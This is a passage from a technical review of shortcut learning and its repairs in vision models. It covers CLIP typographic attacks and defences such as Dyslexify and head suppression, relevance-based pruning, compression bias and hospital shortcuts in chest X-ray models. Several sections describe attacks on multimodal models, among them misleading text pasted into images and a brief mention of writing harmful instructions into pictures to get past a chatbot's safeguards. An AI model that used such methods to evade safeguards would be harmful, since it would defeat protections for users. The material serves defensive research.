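The first two rows give the chance of ranking a real object above its shortcut. The last row gives accuracy averaged over four groups, freight and passenger cars with and without tracks. That test used natural photographs, but only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars had tracks, and the classifier had misclassified one in each of those groups. Correcting the one misclassified freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement. The result is compatible with a real repair but far too small to establish one.

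The fireboat task gives clearer evidence. Fireboats often spray water, so a classifier can use the jets as a shortcut. The researchers strengthened this shortcut by training only on pictures of fireboats with jets and lifeboats without them. They pasted nothing into the photographs, and the test set kept its natural mix of images with and without jets. The repair mainly helped on images without a jet, where the shortcut had been misleading, and accuracy there rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On images with a jet, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%.

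### Counterfactuals compared with projection

Bender and colleagues also compared their method, counterfactual training, with projecting the shortcut out of the embedding and refitting the head. They reported the share of the remaining error, averaged over the groups, that each repair removed. For CelebA, they selected real photographs so that hair colour matched gender in 98% of the training set, then tested on a balanced set. Projection removed 23% of the error and counterfactual training removed 71%. On computer-generated squares, the figures were 53% and 85%. They attribute the difference to large models representing the same concept along several redundant directions. Deleting one direction leaves the others, whereas retraining on examples can teach the head to ignore the concept wherever it appears.

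The comparison favours counterfactuals in one respect, because the researchers used a second classifier without the shortcut to decide which generated pictures to keep. An engineer with only biased data would not have such a classifier. When a person judged whole groups of pictures instead, the share of error removed from an ordinary network on CelebA fell from 33% to 21%. On the squares, using a person instead made almost no difference.

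The hardest natural case was telling crocodiles from lizards in photographs where a classifier could use the background as a shortcut. P-ClArC increased the error by 5%, while RR-ClArC reduced it by 11% and counterfactual training by 16%. The figures for the two ClArC methods come from an earlier study, so small differences may not mean much. A background fills most of the picture and is much harder to isolate than a watermark. Counterfactual training raised average accuracy over the groups only from 57% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

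## Stopping CLIP from reading text in images

CLIP can misclassify an object because it reads text in the image. If somebody sticks a note with the word "iPod" on a teapot, CLIP is likely to label the teapot an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The weakness is broader than an ordinary classifier's reliance on a watermark, which develops only if the mark keeps appearing with one class in the training images. Developers use CLIP in content filters, medical models and chatbots that accept pictures, so the fault can spread to them. Researchers have tested the edits described here on public and research models, but not on production systems.

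### How a word overrides an object

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained on pictures and captions from the web to give each picture an embedding close to its caption's. To classify a new picture, a user writes a list of possible labels, and CLIP picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Words in a picture, such as a brand name, often help identify the right caption, which is probably why CLIP learned to read them.

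*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a likely cause of the attacks, which is that some neurons in the image encoder respond to one idea in several forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero and pictures of the word "spider". OpenAI's post about the research, *multimodal neurons*, describes another neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a dog made the model label the dog a piggy bank.

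By looking for neurons that reacted to text, Goh and colleagues found words that could make CLIP mislabel pictures even though they were not class names, such as "trash" for a waste container and "meow" for a Siamese cat. They pasted each word at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. A classifier built on CLIP's activations then labelled 95% of the "trash" pictures as waste containers and 47% of the "meow" pictures as Siamese cats. Handwritten labels on real objects often fooled the classifier too.

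The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models that handle both images and language by an average of 26%. *QuISE* (2026) describes a different attack, in which researchers wrote harmful instructions into a picture to get past a chatbot's safeguards against harmful text.

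### Replacing "iPod" with a blank

In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues made an early attempt to edit this weakness out of CLIP. They adapted a method that could edit an image generator to, for example, replace every dome with a tree.

The method treats a layer as a lookup table. At each position in the picture, the layer receives one list of numbers, the key, and produces another, the value. To make the network process the word "iPod" as if it were blank paper, an engineer needs one picture with the word and a copy with the word painted white. The engineer records the key $k^*$ that the word produces just before the layer and the value $v^*$ that the blank produces just after it, then changes the layer's weights $W$ so that $k^*$ leads to $v^*$. In the simplest case, a linear layer and a single position, the new weights are

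$$W' = W + \lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the column vector that makes $W'k^* = v^*$, and $C$ is a matrix that records how the keys from other images vary.

The matrix $C$ limits the side effects. Suppose each key has only two numbers and $k^*$ is $(1, 1)$. Other images' keys vary mostly in the first number, so $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an unrelated key $(1, 0)$, the edit then changes the layer's output 9% as much as it does for "iPod" ($0.1/1.1$). Without $C$, it would change the output 50% as much.

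Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on a public CLIP model with phone photographs of six household objects, including a teapot, a mug and a wine bottle. A handwritten "iPod" label consistently made the original model misclassify the objects, but a blank piece of paper did not, so the word was causing the errors. The edited model labelled all six objects correctly. The edit worked whether the training example was a teapot with a handwritten label or a picture of a can opener with typed letters pasted on.

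Ordinary fine-tuning of the later layers on the same single example also corrected most of the errors. But it made the model associate "iPod" with teapots, and the model became much worse at recognising real iPods.

The edit applies to only one word, so an attacker can choose another. Six photographs are also too few to show how reliable it is. A test of the same method on snow is more informative because it used more photographs and a change that occurs naturally. The team used VGG16, a research classifier they had trained on ImageNet. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited a late layer so that the snow would produce the same value as the road.

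Santurkar and colleagues then collected about 20 Flickr photographs for each of six classes, such as school buses and fire trucks on snowy roads, and nine for traffic lights. The edit improved accuracy in several classes, although the only training example was a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. On 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%, or three more errors. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit would be a mistake for any class that people recognise by its snow.

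They also made larger test sets by changing the texture of objects in existing photographs, such as by giving cars wooden wheels. Editing with three examples from one class often corrected more than 20% of the resulting errors in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

The engineer still has to know which concept to edit. Nobody can list every word an attacker might write, so to build a general defence, the engineer has to find the parts of the network that carry information about text of any kind.

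### Finding the heads that carry text

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention heads add information from the patches to an extra token, the class token, whose final value becomes the picture's embedding. Each head divides a total weight of 1 between the class token and the patches, and adds information from each to the class token in proportion to its weight.

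In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry text in five public models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They pasted the name of a wrong class onto pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% by the final layer in every model. Most of the gains came from the attention heads.

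The next step was to find out which heads were responsible. The researchers pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a typographic attention score for each head:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\text{weight on the text patches of picture } x}{\text{weight on all patches of picture } x}$$

If an attention head gives the class token a weight of 0.40, the text patches 0.45 and the other patches 0.15, the image adds $0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75$ to the head's score. In the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

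A high score does not prove that a head carries text. The text was always at the bottom, so a head that favours the bottom of any picture would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested what happened when they ablated the heads:

1. Rank all the heads by score.
2. Take the highest-ranked head not yet tried and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
3. If accuracy on pictures with pasted words does not improve, restore the head and try the next one.
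4. If it does improve, and accuracy on clean pictures remains less than 1 percentage point below the original model's, leave the head off.
5. Stop when the loss on clean pictures would reach 1 point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

This is a greedy search, so it never reconsiders a head it has switched off. The share of heads it switched off ranged from 4.5% in the largest model (26 of 576) to 10.1% in ViT-L, the second smallest (29 of 288).

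The researchers also moved varying amounts of the selected heads' attention weight from the patches to the class token, without switching the heads off. The more weight they moved, the less the pasted word influenced the label, which is good evidence that these heads carry the word into the embedding. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures, the kind of marks that SpRAy had identified as shortcuts.

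### How well Dyslexify worked

Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using digital text in three fonts, but they also tested the edited models on a different kind of image, photographs of words written on sticky notes. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 percentage points in all five models on all three collections of these photographs. This effect is far larger than the one Yasser and colleagues got by ablating gender heads in CLIP.

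They compared the edit with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that does not change the image encoder. Defense-Prefix trains one extra token, which is added to the labels in the text encoder so that CLIP matches them to objects rather than written words. The table shows the results for ViT-L.

| Test set | Unedited | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 attacked pictures) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
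| Disentangling (180 attacked pictures) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (110 attacked pictures) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Dyslexify got 88 more of the RTA-100 pictures right than Defense-Prefix did, but Defense-Prefix got 40 more of the Disentangling pictures right. Both gaps are too large to be chance, and Hufe and colleagues do not explain why the order reverses. A team that tested on only one of these collections could easily have chosen the worse defence for the other.

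A much simpler defence did better than Dyslexify in the one test that compared them. It runs a text detector on the picture and blurs whatever it finds. On ImageNet pictures with pasted words, blurring gave higher accuracy for all five models, including 75.1% against Dyslexify's 72.2% for ViT-L and 79.6% against 68.8% for ViT-G. Blurring changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points.

Blurring is slower because the detector has to process every picture, whereas the edited model takes no longer to run than the original. The comparison used only clear digital lettering, which a detector should find easily. Nobody has compared the two on the sticky-note pictures, where blurring might do worse.

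The edit makes the models considerably worse at tasks where reading is useful. On a standard test of recognising photographed words, it lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points. ViT-L's accuracy fell from 66% to 36% when choosing from a short list of words. Hufe and colleagues say that the edited models are unsuitable for tasks that need text recognition. The models can still read some words, which may partly explain why some attacks still work.

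### A skin-lesion model

Hufe and colleagues also edited WhyLesionCLIP, a public skin-lesion diagnosis model built from ViT-L. They used ISIC 2019, the dataset in which some images show band-aids, to choose a new set of attention heads. They pasted misleading words onto the test images.

| Test set | Clean, before and after the edit | With text, before and after the edit | Share of the attack's damage repaired |
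|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 77.8% → 77.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 70% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% → 84.4% | 62.1% → 81.4% | 88% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% → 32.5% | 19.7% → 26.5% | 55% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% → 40.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% | 31% |

The attacks lowered accuracy by up to about 22 points, and the edit restored up to 19. It restored the least on BCN20k and HAM10k, where the model has to choose among seven or eight diagnoses. Those datasets are also a weak test of transfer to new clinics, because ISIC 2019 includes images from both. All the attack text was added digitally, so the results do not show how the edit would handle pen marks on skin or a label in the camera's view.

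### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures to test each head, and its score measures where a head attends but not what information it passes on. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve both problems. The researchers trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on the heads in the last fifth of the network's layers, with a separate set of readable features for each head. They then used two scores to identify the heads that carry text.

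The clarity score measures how similar the CLIP embeddings are for the pictures that activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike, while a feature for lettering scores low because it activates on pictures that contain similar words but are otherwise unrelated. Calculating the score requires no labels or added text.

The text attribution score uses unlabelled pictures with words added along one edge. It estimates how much more strongly a feature would activate if the head gave more weight to the text patches, and compares this with the same estimate for the other patches.

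Liu and colleagues suppress the chosen heads by moving all of their weight from the patches to the class token. One version of the defence does this for every picture. An adaptive version does it only when a head makes an unusually large contribution. If $\varphi$ is the size of the contribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation on pictures without text, the adaptive version suppresses the head when

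$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models.

| Defence | ImageNet-100, clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Clarity, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
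| Text attribution, always on | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Text attribution, adaptive | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The new methods clearly improve on Dyslexify on RTA-100 and Disentangling, but not on PAINT. Liu and colleagues also tested Dyslexify independently by running its released code. They measured average gains of 11, 18 and 16 points on the three attacked sets, close to the 14, 19 and 18 that Hufe and colleagues reported.

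The paper's headline results are an accuracy gain of up to 46.9 points under attack and a loss of under 1% on clean pictures. The largest gain came from the always-on version with the clarity score, which raised one model's accuracy on Disentangling from 39.4% to 86.2%. That model lost 0.5 points on clean pictures, but the same version lowered the largest model's clean accuracy by 3.3 points. The adaptive version never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.5 points, and its largest gain under attack was 40.0 points.

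The choice of heads mattered. For each model, Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. On average, this changed accuracy by −5.1 to +7.9 points on attacked pictures and lowered it by 4 to 12 points on clean ones. The heads with low clarity beat the best random set in every model, although by only 0.2 points in the largest.

The best threshold for the adaptive version was $\theta = 0.25$ in four of the ten combinations of model and score. If contributions from clean pictures follow a normal distribution, about 40% of them exceed that threshold, so the defence would often suppress a head when there was no attack. Accuracy on clean pictures barely fell, which suggests that the heads contribute little to classifying them. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked pictures, which requires labels, so only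 the search for heads works without them.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), also omits the autoencoder. Its method samples random directions in each head's output and looks for those that respond mainly to text patches. This works better inside a single head than across a whole layer, because a head's output has fewer dimensions and mixes fewer concepts.

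### Where text still gets through

Dyslexify protects only the class token. Many systems, including the chatbot LLaVA, also use the patch tokens, which still contain the text. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit but do not measure its effect.

Liu and colleagues tested three families of public chat models that accept images. Because these models may not have a class token, the researchers ablated the chosen heads' output for every patch. This raised accuracy under attack by about 1 to 2 points in Google's Gemma models and the Qwen models, and hardly changed it in InternVL. In Gemma-3 12B, misleading text lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 94.6% to 49.9% on the easiest set of attacks, and the edit raised it only to 52.3%. On two of the three sets of attacks, ablating random heads in Gemma-3 12B worked about as well. The chosen heads are evidently not the main way that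 text in images affects these models' answers.

Neither team tested its defence against an attacker trying to get around it. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test was not feasible, because an attacker cannot use gradients to improve the choice of words. But even without gradients, anyone with access to an edited model could try thousands of combinations of words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that fool it. *QuISE* describes attacks in which a language model already helps choose the words or where to put them.

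Changing the wording or the font will probably not get past Liu and colleagues' defence, because the chosen heads respond to scrambled letters much as they do to real words. Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme warping, very low contrast or handwriting might, but they list all three as untested. The mention of handwriting is puzzling, since the test collections include words written on sticky notes. Perhaps it refers to less legible writing, but neither team reports results by style of lettering.

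Further training could also undo the edits, but neither team fine-tuned an edited model to see whether its vulnerability to text returned. Hufe and colleagues chose new heads for the skin-lesion model after its medical training, so their experiment does not show whether heads chosen before it would still have been the right ones.

Hufe and colleagues have released their edited models as replacements for ordinary CLIP in systems where misleading text is a bigger risk than losing the ability to read. They name no product that has adopted the models, and Liu and colleagues name none that uses either method. Content filtering, a common use of CLIP, would be a difficult case because a filter has to resist misleading captions but also recognise abusive ones.

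## Pruning vision networks by what their parts do

Dyslexify switched off attention heads to stop text from misleading CLIP. Engineers more often prune a network to make it smaller or faster, as Twitter's did when they used Fisher pruning on the production image cropper. They look for parts that contribute little to the network's answers, whereas an engineer repairing a network looks for a part that contributes a lot for a bad reason. Apart from the cropper, the networks described here are public or research models.

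### Ranking channels and heads by relevance

The simplest pruning rule deletes the smallest weights. But a small weight can matter if it multiplies a large activation, so Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, ranked parts by relevance instead. Relevance is the quantity that some attribution maps display. Their method starts with a relevance of 1 at the correct label and passes it back through the network. Neuron $i$ receives

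$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero.

Suppose neuron $j$ has a relevance of 1 and three inputs, with activations 2, 4 and 3 and weights 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. The products are 1.2, 0.8 and −1.5, so the inputs receive relevances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Pruning by weight size would delete the second connection first, although it supplies 40% of the positive evidence.

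Each channel's score is its total relevance, averaged over some reference images. Yeom and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 5% of channels, trained the network further, and repeated the process. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of pruning by weight size.

| Task, and share of channels removed | VGG-16: unpruned / weight size / relevance | ResNet-50: unpruned / weight size / relevance |
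|---|---|---|
| 15 kinds of scene, 55% | 88.6% / 82.1% / 84.0% | 88.3% / 80.2% / 85.4% |
| 8 kinds of sports event, 55% | 96.0% / 90.2% / 93.3% | 96.2% / 88.3% / 94.2% |
| Cats and dogs, 60% | 99.4% / 97.9% / 98.2% | 98.4% / 97.0% / 98.0% |

Pruning by relevance did best in every comparison in the table, by 0.3 to 6 points. The gap was much larger when the researchers skipped the extra training, which lets a network recover from a poor choice of channels. With three ImageNet classes and ten reference images for each, the largest gap between pruning by relevance and pruning by weight size was 27 to 48 points, depending on the network.

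Two pruning methods can remove the same number of channels but save different amounts of computation. On the scene task, the VGG-16 pruned by relevance needed 6.9 billion multiplications per image. The one pruned by a gradient-based score needed only 4.7 billion but was one point less accurate, which could be the better choice on a phone. Fisher pruning accounted for this difference by including the amount of computation in its score.

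In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched for the relevance rules that worked best for pruning and extended the method to vision transformers. Pruning worked best when they counted negative as well as positive evidence and first removed the parts with relevance closest to zero. The table shows how much they could remove without further training while keeping 95% of the original accuracy on three ImageNet classes.

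| Parts removed | At random | By the 2019 score | By the tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 channels | 6% | 21% | 26% |
| ResNet-18 channels | 5% | 18% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 channels | 5% | 27% | 45% |
| Transformer neurons | 26% | 48% | 57% |
| Transformer attention heads | 47% | 44% | 66% |

The 2019 score did no better than chance on attention heads. The high figures also depend on the task being easy. When ResNet-18 and VGG-16 had to recognise all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers could remove only a few per cent of the channels before accuracy fell noticeably. They could remove about 20% of the transformer's heads or neurons.

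The 2024 paper did not compare its scores with weight size because it considered the question settled by Yeom and colleagues. *C-SWAP*, by Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) of the electronics company Thales, casts doubt on that. It measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the network removed, on a scale from 0 to 100. For ResNet-18 on small images, the 2024 relevance method scored 65.6 and weight size 26.0. For ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, relevance scored 18.2, below weight size at 24.0 and random removal at 30.8.

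The reversal may have occurred because earlier studies often masked channels, while Bauvin and colleagues physically removed them. In networks like ResNet-50, which add one layer's output to a later layer's, removing a channel also requires removing weights elsewhere.

The C-SWAP method relies on ablation. It cuts a neuron's outgoing connections, measures how the probability of the correct label changes, and deletes the neuron unless the cut significantly harms at least one class. It then tests the next neuron in the remaining network, so each test accounts for earlier deletions. C-SWAP scored 80.3 on ResNet-50 and 72.1 on ResNet-18. Measuring the damage directly worked better than estimating it from relevance, but testing a layer of about 2,000 neurons took 50 minutes.

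A pruned network is not necessarily easier to inspect for faults. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### What compression costs on unusual images

All these comparisons use average accuracy, which can hide large losses on a few kinds of image. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, removing the smallest weights during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

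| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images with a changed answer, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The figures for light pruning are weak evidence of harm. At the 5% significance level used, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which hardly changed accuracy, altered the usual answer on 2,019 images, so many of those images are probably borderline. Chance cannot explain the results at 70% and 90% pruning. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

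The images affected by pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. The networks had therefore partly lost the ability to reproduce doubtful labels. The CelebA results are more worrying, because rare attributes were overrepresented among the affected photographs.

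Pruning also made the networks more fragile under distribution shift. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 5% of its original value on ordinary images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% on images with shot noise, the speckle typical of photographs taken in poor light. An engineer who tested the pruned network only on clean images would badly underestimate how much pruning reduces its accuracy at night. Hooker and colleagues note that production systems already use these compression methods widely, especially on phones.

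In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that careful pruning can avoid much of the harm. They trained ResNet-18 networks to predict 40 attributes of CelebA faces and removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights. Their main measure was bias amplification. For example, if women make up 80% of the people with wavy hair in the test photographs but 85% of those the model labels wavy-haired, the amplification is 0.05.

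With up to 90% or 95% of the weights pruned, none of the bias measures rose significantly. Beyond that, bias amplification increased for some groups. Average accuracy did not reflect this increase: it was 90.4% in the unpruned networks and 91.1% with 99.5% of the weights removed.

Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better results partly to longer training and to choosing the smallest weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. Training on all 40 attributes together also helped. An unpruned network trained only to recognise oval faces had a gender amplification of 0.15, compared with 0.04 for one trained on all 40. They also used the unpruned network to predict which images were at risk, and reduced the bias by adjusting decision thresholds and overriding the pruned network on those images.

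### Pruning to narrow a gap between groups

If pruning can widen the accuracy gap between groups, removing different weights might narrow it. *FairPrune* (2022) tries this on skin-disease classifiers. It estimates how much each weight matters to accuracy on each group, such as patients with lighter and darker skin, and removes weights that matter more to the group with higher accuracy.

If removing a weight lowers accuracy by 2 points on lighter skin and 0.5 points on darker skin, the gap narrows by 1.5 points, but diagnoses get worse for both groups. *FairPrune* reports a large improvement in fairness without a large loss of average accuracy. Even so, a smaller gap is a poor measure of success here unless accuracy also rises for the worse-served group. A weight that harms that group would be a much better target, since removing it could help some patients without relying on losses among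 others.

*Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) removes whole channels instead. It reports that adding this pruning to each of several existing methods improved the balance of accuracy and fairness on photographs grouped by skin tone. This kind of pruning requires group labels but doesn't require knowing what a weight or channel represents. If the gap between groups comes from a shortcut, such as the lighting in one clinic's photographs, the estimates could change at another clinic.

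### Removing a shortcut from CLIP

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models trained without labels for any particular task. These models give similar images similar embeddings, which other developers use to build classifiers. The researchers adapted relevance propagation to show which pairs of regions in two images make their embeddings alike.

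CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks came largely from a logo in the corner, while two other public models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three models responded mainly to the people in them. Because the models relied on such different features, Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that training methods, such as CLIP's matching of pictures with captions, are an important influence alongside the training data.

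They then trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck. They added the logo to every test image to break the link between logo and label. As a repair, they removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text.

| Model | Original test images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
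| Ordinary classifier trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The repair recovered all the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the original images. The scores are consistent with a test set of 400 images, in which case the logo had caused a net 18 extra errors. However, recognising trucks rarely requires reading, and Kauffmann and colleagues did not measure how the deletion affected other tasks. Dyslexify's large losses on word recognition suggest that accuracy on some of them would fall.

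They found the same reliance on text in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, when they used it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier's false positive rate was 14% overall but 40% (10 of 25 images without COVID-19) on the more varied of two image sources. They reported no repair for this model.

Their other repair was for detectors that inspect manufactured goods for defects. One detector compared new photographs with pictures of good products, pixel by pixel, and was overly sensitive to fine detail. The researchers imitated a routine software update by switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away. Although image quality improved, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the photographs before they reached the detector brought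 the score back to 0.93.

Both repairs passed a test of the weakness they were designed to remove, so the researchers had correctly identified the cause of the errors. The results provide little evidence of how the models would handle other changes in the data.

### Pruning what trusted images do not use

An engineer who downloads a public model may have no images that contain its shortcut. If a horse classifier relies on a copyright tag and none of the engineer's photographs has one, every attribution map will highlight a horse. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed weakening whatever the trusted images do not use, in the hope that any hidden shortcut is part of it. They multiply each neuron's activation $a_i$ by

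$$c_i = \frac{E[a_i^2]}{E[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $E[a_i^2]$ is the average squared activation on trusted images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron that responds to manes and has an average of 9 keeps 90% of its activation. A neuron that responds to copyright tags and has an average of 0.01 keeps only 1%.

Linhardt and colleagues set out to preserve the original model's explanations on trusted images while making the model less sensitive to everything else. After their simplifications, the formula needs only activations, so explanations play a smaller part than the derivation suggests. The attribution maps help a person decide which images to trust.

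One neuron often encodes both a shortcut and a legitimate feature. A second version of the method therefore finds the directions along which activations vary most across the trusted images, and weakens the other directions. The engineer chooses the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on trusted images by no more than a set amount, usually 5%.

The main tests used up to 700 trusted images per class, then pasted the shortcut onto every test image:

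- In handwritten digits, a mark in the corner had identified many of the eights. Adding it everywhere cost the original research model about 30% of its accuracy. Pruning removed almost all of that effect.
- In skin photographs from ISIC 2019, the second version was the only method to raise accuracy on images with a coloured patch by more than 10 points. It did not remove the patch's influence completely.
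- For cartons with a watermark, the second version was the most robust method in two of three comparisons with similar objects. Ordinary retraining won the third.
- For mountain bikes with a grey border, no method improved on the original public model. The border did little damage, so the cost of pruning outweighed the benefit.

Retraining on the clean skin photographs barely changed accuracy on the patched ones, because nothing in the clean photographs penalised the network for using the patch. Pruning doesn't need an example of the shortcut, and it cannot introduce a new one because it only reduces the network's sensitivity.

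A test on film reviews shows more clearly how much accuracy pruning loses. Linhardt and colleagues trained a language model on data in which a stock sentence appeared only in positive reviews. Adding the sentence to every test review reduced the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance. After pruning, the model scored 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% on reviews with the sentence. Pruning would therefore improve overall accuracy if the sentence appeared in more than about 6% of reviews, but an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut cannot estimate that share.

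The formula also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a skill the network rarely needs. If the trusted images contain no horses in snow, a neuron that helps recognise them may have the same average activation as the copyright-tag neuron, in which case pruning will weaken both equally. Measuring accuracy on the trusted images will not detect the loss. More varied trusted images reduce this risk, and in most of the tests a larger sample preserved more accuracy on clean data. But a larger sample is also more likely to include features that share neurons with the shortcut, which protects the shortcut from pruning.

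Both effects appeared in a research model that identified blond people in CelebA. The researchers pruned it using 200 trusted pictures of blond people and 200 of others. The pruned model gave less weight to a shirt collar as evidence against blond hair, and it found more of the blond people who were men or wore neckties. It found fewer of those who wore hats or appeared in blurred pictures. Their hair was hard to see, so the original model had relied on weaker clues that pruning removed. Linhardt and colleagues suggest running both models after deployment and examining cases where their outputs differ. This would give up any savings in computation, but it could reveal a lost ability that couldn't be tested with the trusted images.

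## Debiased chest X-ray models at new hospitals

For many of the classifier repairs described so far, the only new test data were images onto which researchers had pasted artefacts. Chest X-rays allow a harder test because hospitals in several countries have released large labelled collections, so researchers can correct a model on one hospital's scans and try it on another's. The studies below used research models and, in a few cases, public ones. None of the corrected models was a production system.

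### Hospitals and markers as shortcuts

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the others.

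A model trained to detect pneumonia on Mount Sinai and NIH scans had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that a random scan with the disease scores higher than a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The 0.931 overstated how well the model detected pneumonia, because the model also benefited from telling the two hospitals apart. It lost only that advantage in Indiana. Ranking patients purely by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, while the model's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone.

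Zech and colleagues confirmed this by building training sets that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

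The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is clear. The more strongly a scan's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored elsewhere.

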